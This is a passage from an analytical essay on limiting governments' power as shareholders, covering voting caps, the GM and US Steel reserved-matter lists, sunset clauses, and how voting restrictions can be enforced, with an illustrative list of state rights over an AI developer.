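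To stop shareholders from getting around its 10% voting limit by acting together, the AXIA Energia charter applies a single limit to all shareholders who have a voting agreement, are under common control or share a manager with discretion over their votes. It also groups shareholders who send the same representative to the meeting, with an exception for banks that hold shares on behalf of foreign investors. Those running the meeting can demand documents to check for these ties. They can't easily catch a private investor who has signed no agreement but votes with the government because he hopes for a contract or fears a regulator. His votes fall under his own limit, so he and the government can together cast up to 20%.

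## Lists of matters on which the state may vote or veto

Unlike a voting cap, a list of reserved matters gives the state a say only on the decisions in the list. Renault's contract with the French state combined a cap with a list.

These lists can reduce or increase a shareholder's power. A large shareholder can agree to vote only on the listed matters, as the US government did at General Motors in 2009. A shareholder with little or no money in the company can instead receive a veto over the listed matters, as the US government did at US Steel in 2025. The veto usually comes with a golden share, a special share whose rights are out of proportion to its economic value.

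### The Treasury's 2009 principles

On 31 May 2009, the day before General Motors entered bankruptcy, the Obama administration announced how it would act as a shareholder. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009) lists four principles. The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable. It might set conditions before investing, including changes to a company's board. After investing, it would stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on boards. As a common shareholder, it would vote only on "core governance issues", including the choice of directors and major transactions.

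These principles were policy, and no company or investor could have sued over a breach. The list was also open-ended, because the Treasury wrote "including" and so could later decide that another subject was a core issue. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the General Motors Restructuring* (2009), an official described the principles as the government's "intention" and applied them to its other rescue investments. Another official told reporters that "we are shareholders, like a lot of other people who don't control companies", although the government was about to own roughly 60% of General Motors.

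When the Treasury voted its Citigroup shares in April 2010, it explained why it stayed silent on other matters (quoted in Marron 2010, *How Did Treasury Vote Its Citigroup Shares?*). It said it might well have a view on shareholders' proposals about corporate governance, but thought it wrong to use its shares to advance public policy. It thought Congress or the SEC should settle such questions with rules for every company.

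### General Motors before and after the share sale

General Motors' *Stockholders Agreement* (2009) came six weeks after the principles. Its parties are the company, the Treasury, a Canadian government company and a trust that pays for retired carworkers' health care. The Treasury received 304.1 million of the 500 million common shares, or 60.8%, according to General Motors' report to the SEC on the deal. It also chose ten of the 13 initial directors.

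The agreement had two phases, divided by the initial public offering (IPO) of 2010, in which General Motors' shares returned to the stock market. Before the IPO, the Treasury could vote as it liked on everything, provided that it supported the director nominated by Canada and the one nominated by the trust. After the IPO, it "shall not vote" except on a closed list:

- the removal of directors
- the election of directors
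- mergers, takeovers and sales of the whole business that need a shareholder vote
- changes to the charter or bylaws that could affect any of these.

On every other subject, the Treasury had to refrain from voting unless the shareholders could not act without its votes, in which case it had to vote in proportion to the other shareholders, a practice called echo voting. This might happen with a charter change that did not affect directors or control but needed a majority of the votes outstanding. If a decision needed only a majority of the votes cast, the Treasury did not vote, because the other shareholders could decide without it.

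The agreement also excluded Canada, the trust, and the company's directors and executives from the shareholders whose votes the Treasury had to copy, so insiders could not use the government's block to multiply their votes.

The table separates the policy from the contract.

| Subject | 2009 principles (policy) | Contract before the IPO | Contract after the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| electing directors | may vote | may vote, but must support two outside nominees | may vote, but must support the trust's nominee |
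| mergers and sale of the company | may vote | may vote | may vote |
| other shareholder decisions | no vote, unless "core" | may vote | silent, or proportional if its votes are needed |
| government employees as directors | none | no ban | no ban |
| daily operations | no interference | not covered | not covered |

The contract therefore restricted the government least when its stake was largest. With 60.8% of the shares, the Treasury could pass any ordinary resolution alone, and only its own policy kept it from doing so. The health trust held another 17.5% and had to vote in proportion to the other shareholders on every subject, including directors. If everyone voted and all the other shareholders except the trust opposed the Treasury, the trust's shares would have raised the Treasury's total to 73.7%. Since the drafters neutralised the trust's vote on directors, they plainly knew how to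 do the same to the government's and chose not to.

The Treasury's votes at General Motors are harder to trace than its votes at Citigroup. In the statement that Marron quotes, the Treasury said it was "abiding by the same principles" at the few other companies whose common stock it owned. It said this several months before the IPO, when the contract would have let it vote on anything. If the statement is accurate, the Treasury was limiting its votes under its own policy, even though no contract required it to. But the statement is the Treasury's own account, and it lists no votes at General Motors.

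The later restriction was harder to amend than Intel's or Citigroup's, because all four parties had to sign any amendment. General Motors' consent alone would have been a poor safeguard, since the Treasury had picked most of its board, but Canada and the trust were not beholden to the Treasury in that way. The agreement also covered any voting shares the Treasury later acquired by any means, whereas Intel's covers only shares from the deal itself.

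If the Treasury failed to vote proportionally when required, General Motors could cast the votes itself, and its count would prevail over the government's. The parties also agreed that a court could order compliance. Other shareholders had no rights under the agreement.

The agreement still left gaps. The clause for the period after the IPO mentions only votes at meetings, while the clause for the earlier period also mentions written consents. On a literal reading, the government could have signed a written consent on any subject after the IPO, if the company's charter allowed shareholders to act that way. The agreement also bound the Treasury "only in its capacity as stockholder". The Treasury was also General Motors' lender, and as a lender it could refuse to release loan money from escrow. Earlier in 2009, it had pushed out the company's chief executive without needing any votes.

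### The US Steel golden share

The US government owned no shares in US Steel when Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed to buy the company. President Biden blocked the nearly $15 billion purchase on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it in June 2025, on terms set out in a national security agreement and in US Steel's new charter. Those terms gave the government one share with no economic value, the right to appoint and remove one director, and a list of vetoes.

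Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from Article VI of the charter. US Steel needs written consent to do anything on that list.

| Decision that needs consent | Ends |
|---|---|
| change the charter | no date |
| change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate outside the United States | no date |
| reduce, waive or delay promised capital investment | no date |
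| close, idle or sell the Granite City Works in Illinois | June 2027 |
| close, idle or sell any other production site | June 2035 |
| disregard the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | no date |
| make a material acquisition of an American competitor of US Steel or its suppliers | no date |
| let average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | no date |
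| accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | no date |
| cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States | no date |

The US Steel list gives the government the final say over decisions that management would otherwise make, most of which shareholders ordinarily have no vote on. For example, if the index price of a steel product averages $800 a ton, US Steel needs the government's permission to let its own average price fall below $680. The General Motors list, by contrast, left the government with only some of a majority owner's usual votes.

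The vetoes are narrower than some descriptions of them. Techdirt says the list covers executive pay, but the clause restricts only cuts to base salaries, so the government cannot veto a bonus. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, lists a veto on moving production or jobs abroad, which is not a separate item in Article VI. The sourcing item has an exception for changes "intended to benefit the Corporation", which managers could claim of almost any change. The plant items don't apply to temporary idling or to closures forced by events outside the company's control.

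A decision taken without consent is void from the start. This is a strong sanction against a merger or a charter amendment, which a court can treat as if it never happened. It is less effective against the closure of a steelworks, because declaring the closure void doesn't restart the furnaces or bring back the workers. The government would then need a court order or a penalty under the national security agreement.

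### Who holds the veto

While Donald Trump is president, US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time it requires the consent of the "CMAs", which S&P Global identifies as the Treasury and Commerce departments. A later president would not hold the veto under the charter, but could normally tell the treasury and commerce secretaries how to use it. The White House told reporters that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) points out that the charter's wording does not support that.

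Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the golden share. In the November letter, he made William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, his designee for consents and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both men keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. US Steel and Nippon Steel had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director, which presumably meant independent of the companies, since Shapiro is a government employee. The 2009 principles would have ruled out appointing a government employee as a director.

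This arrangement is close to the opposite of a voting restriction if the aim is to keep a head of government out of a company's decisions. The president can block a decision at US Steel by refusing to sign, whereas to use the government's Intel shares he would have to instruct a department that has promised to vote with the board.

### How the government has used it

The first reported veto came within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close the Granite City steelworks, putting 800 people out of work. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the administration refused consent and the company backed down. But from 18 June 2027 US Steel will be able to close the plant without the administration's consent.

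Granite City also shows that a veto can force a company to continue an activity as well as stop it from starting one, depending on which course requires consent. The item prohibits closure without consent, so refusing consent forced US Steel to keep operating a plant it wanted to shut.

In 2026 the golden share became an issue in pay talks as US Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs negotiated new contracts with the United Steelworkers union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) describes the government's agreement as a complication for both companies. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, thinks it also puts Trump in a difficult position. Much of this is probably due to the charter, which bars US Steel from cutting base salaries or closing most of its plants without the president's consent. The company has therefore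 lost two threats an employer might normally use in such talks. If it asked for his consent, he would have to side openly with the company or with the union.

The Harvard Law Review piece defends the golden share, arguing that ordinary national security agreements set fixed limits, whereas a veto lets the company make its case and lets the government relent when circumstances change. It also notes that the government can obtain such terms only if the company accepts them, and that courts have little room to second-guess the president on national security.

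This flexibility is also the main danger. The consent clause sets no test for refusing and no deadline for an answer, so a president could withhold consent for a harmless acquisition until the company did something unrelated that he wanted, such as hiring in a particular state. A fixed rule would not give him that leverage. A company can refuse the terms at the start, but US Steel needed the government's approval to complete a sale that its shareholders had already voted for by a large majority.

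### Whether to include the election of directors

The hardest choice in either kind of list is whether to include the election of directors. The General Motors list included it, so the Treasury kept its main source of power. The Treasury could also propose its own slate of candidates, after offering Canada a share of the places. A state with 40 of 100 shares needs few other votes to win such a contest. If the other shareholders cast 48 of their 60 votes, the total is 88 and a simple majority is 45, so the state needs only five of the 48.

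If the list leaves out directors, the state can't intervene when managers are ruining the company or running it dangerously. Not voting may even protect them, because removing a director in Delaware generally takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote. If a state with 40 of 100 shares has promised not to vote, the other shareholders need 51 of their 60 shares, or 85%, to remove a director. The General Motors fallback would help, because the state would vote its shares in the same proportion as the other shareholders. If they voted 36 to 24 for removal, the state would add 24 votes for and 16 against, and the director would be removed by 60 votes to 40.

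The US Steel list is close to this second design. The government appoints one director, and Nippon Steel elects the others. If the managers neglected safety at the mills, the president could veto their proposals on listed matters, but he could not vote them out.

A compromise is to let the state vote on removing directors but not on choosing them. The General Motors agreement lists the two separately, so a drafter could keep the vote on removal and delete the other. The remaining directors can ordinarily fill the vacancy, and the state would have no vote when the seat next came up for election. Ministers could still influence other decisions by threatening to dismiss directors. The list could therefore allow a vote for removal only after a specified failure, but someone would have to decide whether the failure had occurred. Intel's exceptions initially leave that judgement to the government,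 which defeats much of the purpose of requiring a failure.

### An illustrative list for an AI developer

The following list is an illustration and does not come from any real agreement. It assumes that a state owns 20% of a company that trains AI models. "Vote" means the state votes its 20% stake and can be outvoted. "Consent" means the company cannot go ahead without the state's agreement.

| Matter | Right | What the state could do | What it could not do |
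|---|---|---|---|
| merger or sale of the company | vote | help defeat a buyer it distrusts | start a sale or choose the buyer |
| transfer of the most capable models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) to another owner | consent | stop the company from selling its models separately to avoid a merger vote | demand a copy for itself |
| weakening safety rules below those in force when the state invested | consent | keep existing tests and limits in place | write new rules or order a model's release |
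| removing directors after an independent body has found a serious safety failure | vote | help dismiss the people responsible | vote on their successors |
| changing this list | consent | keep the rights it has | give itself new ones |

On all other shareholder decisions, the state would follow the General Motors rule, voting only when its votes were needed and then in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. It would have no say over what the models may tell users, which customers the company serves, or whom it hires.

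The item on removing directors matters most in a crisis. If the state is allowed to vote and votes for removal, the other shareholders need 31 of their 80 votes (39%) to remove a director. If the state is not allowed to vote, they need 51 (64%). In either case, the state can't remove a director alone.

The list deliberately leaves out training itself. An item requiring consent before the company halted a training run would work like the Granite City veto, and a president could use it to keep a dangerous run going. Requiring consent to restart would give the company a reason never to pause. Similarly, if the safety item covered every rule the company ever adopted, managers would hesitate to try a strict rule because they might not be able to undo it. Measuring from the date of the investment avoids this, because the company can tighten its rules and later loosen them as long as it stays above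 the original level.

The state could also use its consent under the weights item or the safety item to bargain for concessions, as at US Steel. It would help to set a deadline after which silence counts as consent, and to require published reasons for any refusal. These safeguards would do little if the list gave the president the power to consent, because he could refuse within the deadline, cite national security, and wait for the company to offer him something.

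## Clauses that end a stake, a right or a restriction

Some of the US government's vetoes at US Steel have an end date. Its power to keep the Granite City steelworks open, for example, expires in June 2027. A sunset clause like this ends a stake, a right or a restriction on a set date or when a set event occurs.

A sunset clause can end the government's power to buy shares, its ownership of shares it has already bought, a special right such as a veto, or a limit on its votes. All of these reduce the government's power except the last, which increases it.

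| What expires | Example | Date | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the power to buy shares | US bank rescue law of 2008 | October 2010 | every share it has bought |
| the stake | Germany's shares in the airline Lufthansa | October 2023 at the latest | nothing |
| a special right | US veto on closing Granite City | June 2027 | its other vetoes at US Steel |
| a limit on votes | French state's cap at Renault | probably November 2023 | its shares, without the cap |

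Special rights can also end in steps. For example, the Brazilian government loses board seats at Eletrobras in stages if its stake shrinks. Other events transfer a right instead of ending it. After President Trump leaves office, the US Steel vetoes pass to two government departments.

### Ending the power to buy

Under *Title 12—Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code, the US Treasury's power to buy troubled assets was to end on 31 December 2009. The Treasury secretary could extend it to October 2010 by certifying to Congress why the extension was needed and what it was expected to cost. Then-secretary Timothy Geithner did so three weeks before the deadline, and he did not need Congress's approval (The Washington Times, 2009). A Senate bill, the *TARP Sunset Act of 2009* (U.S. Congress, 2009), would have removed the secretary's power to extend the programme, but it did not become law. In 2015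 Congress reopened a small part of the programme, allowing up to $2 billion more for existing participants in a housing scheme until the end of 2017.

The Treasury did not have to sell anything by any of these dates. A separate clause of the 2008 law, reproduced on govinfo, lets it hold assets it has already bought and complete purchases it has already promised, even after the sunset. The Treasury therefore still owned General Motors shares three years after its power to make new commitments had ended.

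### When a limit on votes ends before the stake

Suppose a state buys 20% of a company and promises not to vote its shares for five years, but sets no date for selling them. In the sixth year it still owns the shares and can vote them. A government that wants influence only has to wait, and by then the votes may be controlled by a new head of government who didn't make the promise.

When a power to buy shares expires, the government has to persuade the legislature to renew it, so deadlock keeps the state from buying into new companies. Deadlock has the opposite effect when a statutory ban on voting expires, because the state can then vote its shares.

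A voting agreement can also lapse when the state's holding falls below a threshold, on the theory that a small shareholder needs no restraint. The state can then gain voting power by selling shares. Suppose it holds 12 of 100 shares and must echo the other shareholders' votes as long as it holds at least 10. If it sells 3, it can vote the remaining 9 as it likes. If the other shareholders cast 63 votes, a proposal the state opposes now needs more than 36 of them, or 57.1%, to pass. Before the sale, it needed only more than half.

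A company can accidentally end a limit on the government's votes if the limit lapses when the government's stake falls below a threshold. Intel's agreement with the Commerce Department has no such threshold. If it had ended when the government's stake, including the shares in escrow, fell below 8.2%, Intel's sale of new shares in August 2026 would have freed the department's votes. The sale cut that stake from 8.4% to about 8.0%, although the department had sold no shares.

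A voting limit with an emergency exception and a compulsory review would offer two benefits of an expiry date without freeing the government's votes if nobody acts. The exception would let a later government help remove directors who were running a company dangerously, which a permanent limit might prevent. The review would make somebody reconsider the rule.

A limit is safer if it lasts as long as the state owns the shares, as the limits at Intel and under the CARES Act do.

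### Promised and actual exits

Germany's stake in Lufthansa is the clearest case of a government meeting an exit deadline. In June 2020, after the European Commission approved the aid, a German rescue fund agreed to support the airline with up to €6 billion. The fund used €306 million of this to buy 20% of the shares. The rest was "silent participations", a German form of investment that resembles a loan.

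The fund promised to sell those shares at the market price by 31 December 2023, according to Lufthansa Group's *Economic Stabilization Fund approves Lufthansa's stabilization package* (2020). The promise applied only if Lufthansa repaid the silent participations and the share price reached at least the €2.56 the fund had paid per share, plus 12% interest a year. That minimum would have been about €3.80 by the end of 2023 if the interest compounded. The fund could also convert part of its aid into another 5% of the shares if Lufthansa missed its payments.

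Lufthansa's capital increase in autumn 2021 brought the deadline forward. If the fund took part, it would start selling no earlier than six months after the capital increase and finish within 24 months, according to Lufthansa Group's *Deutsche Lufthansa AG decides on EUR 2.1 billion capital increase* (2021). This timetable again depended on repayment, which Lufthansa completed that November. The fund sold its last shares in September 2022, a year early. It received €1.07 billion in total, about €760 million more than it had paid (Deutsche Finanzagentur, *WSF beendet Beteiligung an der Lufthansa*, 2022). The remaining conditions of the rescue ended when the fund sold its stake (Lufthansa Group, *Stabilization of Deutsche Lufthansa AG successfully completed*).

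It is not entirely clear who set the deadline. A Lufthansa policy brief, *Completely in private hands again* (Lufthansa Group, 2022), calls it a "deadline set by the EU", while the company's notices to investors describe an undertaking by the fund. The difference would have mattered if Germany had wanted more time, because a government can't release itself from a condition the Commission imposed.

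The table compares Lufthansa with three other rescues.

| Stake | What the government promised | Last shares sold | Time as shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | sale as soon as practicable | December 2010 | 17 months |
| Lufthansa | sale by the end of 2023, later by October 2023, on conditions | September 2022 | about 2 years |
| General Motors | sale as soon as practicable | December 2013 | almost 4½ years |
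| Royal Bank of Scotland, now NatWest | sale only at value for money | May 2025 | almost 17 years |

The US Treasury applied the same principle, selling "as soon as practicable", to Citigroup and General Motors, but it took three times as long to sell its entire stake in General Motors. Investors could therefore learn very little from the phrase about when the government would sell.

The British government took longest. It first sold Royal Bank of Scotland shares in 2015, about seven years after the rescue, according to Retail Banker International's *UK government exit NatWest Group*. More than half of the £24.8 billion it raised from sales came from a trading plan that began in August 2021, under which shares were sold gradually on the stock market. *NatWest Group* (Reynolds, 2025), a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, explains that the government sold shares only when doing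 so was value for money.

The British government was still voting its NatWest shares five weeks before it sold the last of them. UK Government Investments' *UKGI statement re* (2025) reports that the company managing the shares voted for 26 of the 27 resolutions at the bank's annual meeting. It did not vote on the other one, which renewed the bank's authority to buy back shares from the Treasury.

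Lufthansa was the only one of the four with a fixed date for selling the government's shares, but it is weak evidence that such dates make governments sell. Air travel recovered and the shares were worth far more than the fund had paid, so the fund had little reason to keep them. A stake that had lost money by the deadline would be a harder test, but in that case the 2020 terms would have let the German government keep its shares.

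### The sale requirement in the House bill

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which contains a vaguer duty to sell. The bill would amend the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance industry for national defence. The Pentagon used that law in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, but the law does not explicitly authorise share purchases, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), an overview of the bill for members of Congress. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August.

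The House bill would forbid a purchase under the act if it left the government as a whole with 15% or more of a company's shares. The limit applies only to purchases under this law, so the order of purchases matters. If the Commerce Department already held 10% of a company, the Pentagon would have to stop just short of another 5%. If the Pentagon bought 14% first, Commerce could then use a different law to buy 10%, for a total of 24%. The government's share could also pass 15% without a purchase. If it held 14 of 100 shares and the company bought back 10 from other investors, the government would own 15.6%, and the limit would not require it to sell.

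The duty to sell is much weaker than the ceiling. The official who made an investment "shall seek to sell" it "as soon as commercially feasible", in line with similar investors in the company and "taking into consideration the national security interests of the United States". Shares in a listed company can nearly always be sold at some price, so "feasible" presumably means at an acceptable price, and the official would decide what was acceptable. These officials head federal agencies, and a president who wanted to keep a stake could ask them to conclude that national security required it.

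The comparison with similar investors is the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders can see when large private shareholders sell. But people can disagree about which investors are similar, and some private investors hold shares for decades.

Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, dismisses both the ceiling and the duty to sell as meaningless. DeHaven extends his argument against limits on state ownership to this bill, including its sale clause. Reason's criticism seems right about the duty to sell but too harsh about the ceiling, because Congress can check a number and this one would rule out a stake as large as the Treasury's 60.8% of General Motors.

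The bill's equity clauses do not limit how the government votes its shares. Officials would have to send two congressional committees the terms of each investment, including any governance rights, within ten days after making it. The Senate's defence bill would let Congress see the terms before the government invests.

A condition such as "when feasible" makes sense because an unlisted mining company may have no willing buyer for years, and a fixed date could force the government to accept whatever a single bidder offered. Lufthansa's terms used a better condition, repayment of the aid. Anyone could check whether the aid had been repaid, and repayment depended on the company, so the government could not delay its own exit by declaring the time unsuitable. A drafter could combine a condition like that with a final date, and let an independent body grant a short extension if there was no real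 market.

### Renewal by the legislature

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. In the past 40 years, Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

The recent renewals have been short. In November 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight reported, and it later moved the date to 30 September 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) then changed it to 11 December 2026. That last change was one section of a bill that kept the whole federal government funded, so a member of Congress who wanted the act to expire would have had to vote against the funding. The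 Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Renewal has become routine, but the deadline still gives Congress a regular chance to attach conditions. The House bill, for example, combines limits on share purchases with an extension to 30 September 2031.

However, those limits would apparently expire on the same day as the power to buy. If Congress then let the act lapse, the government would no longer have to sell its shares. The law on the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital avoids this problem for loans. The office's power to make new loans ends on 1 October 2028, but existing loans stay subject to the same requirements, as PolicyRisk's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026) shows. The House bill could include a similar sentence for shares.

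### Whether forced sales lose public money

The main objection to a fixed sale date is that buyers know the government has to sell. They can wait until the last weeks and offer less. If the government sells a $10 billion stake at a 5% discount, taxpayers lose $500 million. The date may also fall during a market slump, when a private owner would keep the shares.

British ministers cancelled a planned sale of NatWest shares to the general public and sold only at market value. The public sale could have cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of pounds, according to a government statement reproduced in Caithness Business' *Government completes exit from NatWest*.

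But waiting for a better price is also risky. The government's Intel shares lost more than half their value between June and November 2026. A deadline to sell in November would have raised far less than one in June, but so would waiting from June to November for a higher price.

Britain's two big bank rescues also show that holding shares for longer doesn't guarantee a profit. The government left Lloyds after almost nine years with £894 million more than it had put in. It left NatWest after almost 17 years with a loss of £10.5 billion, or 23% of the £45.5 billion it had spent. The government's defence was that a collapse would have had "far greater economic costs and social consequences" (quoted in Tuahene, 2025, *NatWest returns to private ownership after 17 years*). That is a good reason for having bought the shares, but it doesn't help in deciding when to sell them. An earlier sale might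 have lost even more.

A long selling period reduces what a deadline costs taxpayers. The German fund had 18 months to sell its Lufthansa shares, so it could choose when to sell and do so in several blocks. A minimum price also protects taxpayers, but it lets the state keep its shares when the price is low, which is often when a company is weakest and most dependent on the government's goodwill.

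If the worry is political control, a deadline could end the government's votes without requiring it to sell its shares. The company's charter could provide that any shares the government still held after the deadline would carry no votes until someone else bought them. The government could then wait for a better price, but it would not gain influence by waiting.

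## Who can hold a government to a voting restriction

A company's charter can stop a government's votes from counting because the people who count the ballots apply the charter themselves. Most other restrictions can be enforced only if someone objects to a breach, and often only if a judge agrees. If a US cabinet secretary votes shares that a rule forbids her to vote, whether anyone can undo the votes depends largely on whether the rule is in a statute, a charter, a contract or a policy.

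### A breach of statute

The CARES Act forbids the Treasury secretary to vote, but it doesn't make a forbidden vote void or give anyone a right to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must therefore rely on general law. The plaintiff first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A shareholder who was outvoted or a director who lost her seat because of the secretary's votes could probably show such an injury. Taxpayers generally can't, because they share their grievance with everyone else. Individual members of Congress usually fail for similar reasons.

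The plaintiff must also overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress consented to many suits in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The act lets people whom an agency has wronged seek remedies other than money, such as an order not to vote. The government might argue that filling in a ballot isn't the kind of decision the act covers. If that argument succeeded, the plaintiff would need an older type of claim, that an official exceeded her legal powers. A flat ban on voting helps with either claim because it leaves the secretary no discretion for a judge to respect.

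There is a good argument that the court should also strike out the votes, since an official can't use a power that Congress has withheld. Whether that changes the result depends on how many votes the proposal needs. Suppose it gets 540 votes, including the secretary's 100, with 300 against. Without hers it has 440, which is still a majority of the votes cast but short of the 501 that a merger needs. Judges are reluctant to undo a merger after the companies have combined, so an opponent would do better to ask for an order before the meeting.

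A shareholder could instead use Delaware's procedure for disputed votes, but the case might not stay in Delaware's courts. Federal law generally lets an agency move a suit against it from state to federal court, as the Commerce Department did with Paisner's suit over the Intel stake. A shareholder who began in the Court of Chancery could therefore still have to meet the federal rules on standing.

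Congress also decides whether officials may waive a rule. The CARES Act lets the Treasury secretary waive its limits on share buybacks, dividends and executive pay for Federal Reserve lending programmes. The secretary must find the waiver necessary to protect the government's interests and be available to explain it to two congressional committees. The text on PolicyRisk includes no such waiver power for the vote ban, so the secretary can't waive it.

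Only a new statute can remove the ban. That normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Congress amended the section of the CARES Act that contains the ban in December 2020 and December 2022, both times in very large spending laws. It could delete the ban the same way, with one line in a spending law and possibly without debating it.

The president's veto makes it important to pass a ban early. If Congress enacts one before the government buys any shares, a president who wants to vote them needs Congress to change the law. Once he can already vote the shares, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to take that power away over his objection. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about federal agencies in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*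 (2026). He expected presidents to veto any law that reduced the regulatory power they had gained.

A later law could also weaken a ban without mentioning it. The CARES Act's lending power applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If a future investment law used the same phrase, officials could argue that it overrode older limits on voting. Judges are reluctant to find silent repeals, but a careful drafter would still restate the ban in the new law.

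### A breach of the charter

If the charter gives the secretary's shares no votes, she is the one who has to sue, as Brazil's president did over Eletrobras. But a government may be able to get votes without changing the rule on its existing shares. Many American charters let the board create new classes of preferred stock and set their voting rights without asking the shareholders. A board eager to please the government could issue it a new class with votes, although stock exchange rules limit this at listed companies. A charter can prevent this by restricting the votes of any stock the government holds, whatever its class.

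Congress could also override the charter, because charters rest on state law and a valid federal statute prevails over state law. It could provide, for example, that every share the United States owns carries one vote regardless of the charter. The other shareholders might claim compensation for their lost influence, but money would not restore their control. A charter restriction is therefore a strong defence against a president acting alone, but a weak one if the president's party controls Congress.

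### A breach of contract

When a private shareholder breaks a voting agreement, the other side can ask a court to order it to vote as agreed, but there may be no court that can give that order to the federal government.

This is because Congress has divided its consent to be sued. Under the Tucker Act, people with contract claims against the United States must take them to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains that this court can award damages but can't order the government to keep funding a grant, even temporarily. Federal district courts can issue orders under the APA. But the APA's consent doesn't apply if another law that allows suits against the government implicitly rules out the order the plaintiff wants, and judges have long read the Tucker Act as ruling out orders to perform a contract.

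Two recent Supreme Court rulings on cancelled grants have made this harder for plaintiffs. PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, reports that in *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Court held that the government's consent to suit under the APA probably did not extend to a suit to enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money". In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, four months later, the other justices split evenly and Justice Amy Coney Barrett decided the outcome. According to the law firm Blank Rome, she let a district court review the agency's guidance on research grants but sent challenges to the cancellations themselves to the Court of Federal Claims.

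Neither case was about votes. A company could argue that the April ruling doesn't stop it from using the APA, because a promise to vote with the board is not an obligation to pay money. The government would answer that the promise exists only because of a contract, so a suit to enforce it is a contract claim whatever remedy the plaintiff asks for. Given the older decisions, the government probably has the stronger argument. If it prevailed, the company could bring its claim only in a court that can't order the government to vote as promised.

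The boundary between the two kinds of court is still unsettled, however. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports that a federal district court in Illinois kept jurisdiction over a challenge to cancelled grants. Barrett's distinction might also help some companies. If a president ordered every department to vote against directors who had criticised him, a company could try to challenge the general order in a district court, even if it couldn't sue there over its own agreement. The company would still have to show that the order broke a law.

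A criticism of the grant rulings suggests a fairly simple repair. The Regulatory Review's *Misframing the Trump-Era Appropriations Battles* (2026) argues that the government's duty to pay many of these grants comes mainly from statutes and regulations, so the disputes aren't really about contracts. Voting promises now come only from contracts, but Congress could pass a one-sentence law requiring every department to keep the voting promises it makes to companies. A breach would then violate a statute too, and the company would have a much better case for a district court order.

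Officials can't waive the government's sovereign immunity by contract, because only Congress can waive it. The Treasury accepted in the General Motors agreement that a court could order compliance, but this may not have given any court the power to do so. Intel's agreement restricts disputes to the federal district court in Washington and the Court of Federal Claims, but it gives neither court any new powers.

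Citigroup and General Motors had more protection in practice, because in some circumstances they could cast the government's votes themselves. If the Treasury had objected to Citigroup's use of the proxy, it would have had to get a court to stop the bank.

### What a company could recover, and what it could forgive

Damages would be a poor substitute for the vote. If the secretary's 100 votes made no difference to the result, the company has lost nothing. If they defeated a merger that would have paid $60 a share when the market price was $50, the owners of the other 900 shares have missed out on a total of $9,000, but the company itself has lost little more than the cost of preparing the deal.

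Those owners can't easily claim the $9,000. The Regulatory Review notes that the Court of Federal Claims hears claims only from parties to a contract and from people who rely on a law that requires the government to pay. Intel's agreement also denies other shareholders any right to enforce the voting clause.

The harm from a breach in a director election is even harder to price, since nobody can say with much confidence what the company would have earned under the directors who lost. If the government's votes replaced the whole board, the new directors would decide whether the company should sue over their own election. A shareholder could try to sue on the company's behalf, but would first have to show that the board couldn't judge the matter fairly. Paisner makes that argument about Intel's present directors, saying they feared for their personal and professional relationships after the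 administration's threats.

A company can also waive the restriction. Intel's agreement requires a waiver to be in writing, signed by an authorised officer, and to mention the clause expressly. Intel's management might sign one under pressure, or because it privately wanted a result that the board didn't dare to recommend. The agreement does protect Intel from accidental waivers, since Intel can overlook one breach and still object to the next.

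Congress could also release the department from the voting restriction. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a change in banking law broke promises that regulators had made to several savings banks. Intel would probably be in a weaker position than those banks, because it agreed that the Commerce Department may amend the contract unilaterally where a later statute requires it. A statute that ordered the department to vote independently might therefore not put the department in breach.

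The promise also depends on the validity of the deal. An official generally can't bind the government to a promise she had no authority to make. Intel warned investors that any branch of government might later find the transactions unauthorised or void. A new administration that disliked the voting clause could argue that the deal was invalid, but that would put its own shares at risk. A ruling against the voting clause alone would suit it better, because under the agreement the other terms would ordinarily survive, and the department could vote its shares freely while the two sides negotiated a replacement clause.

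### A change of policy

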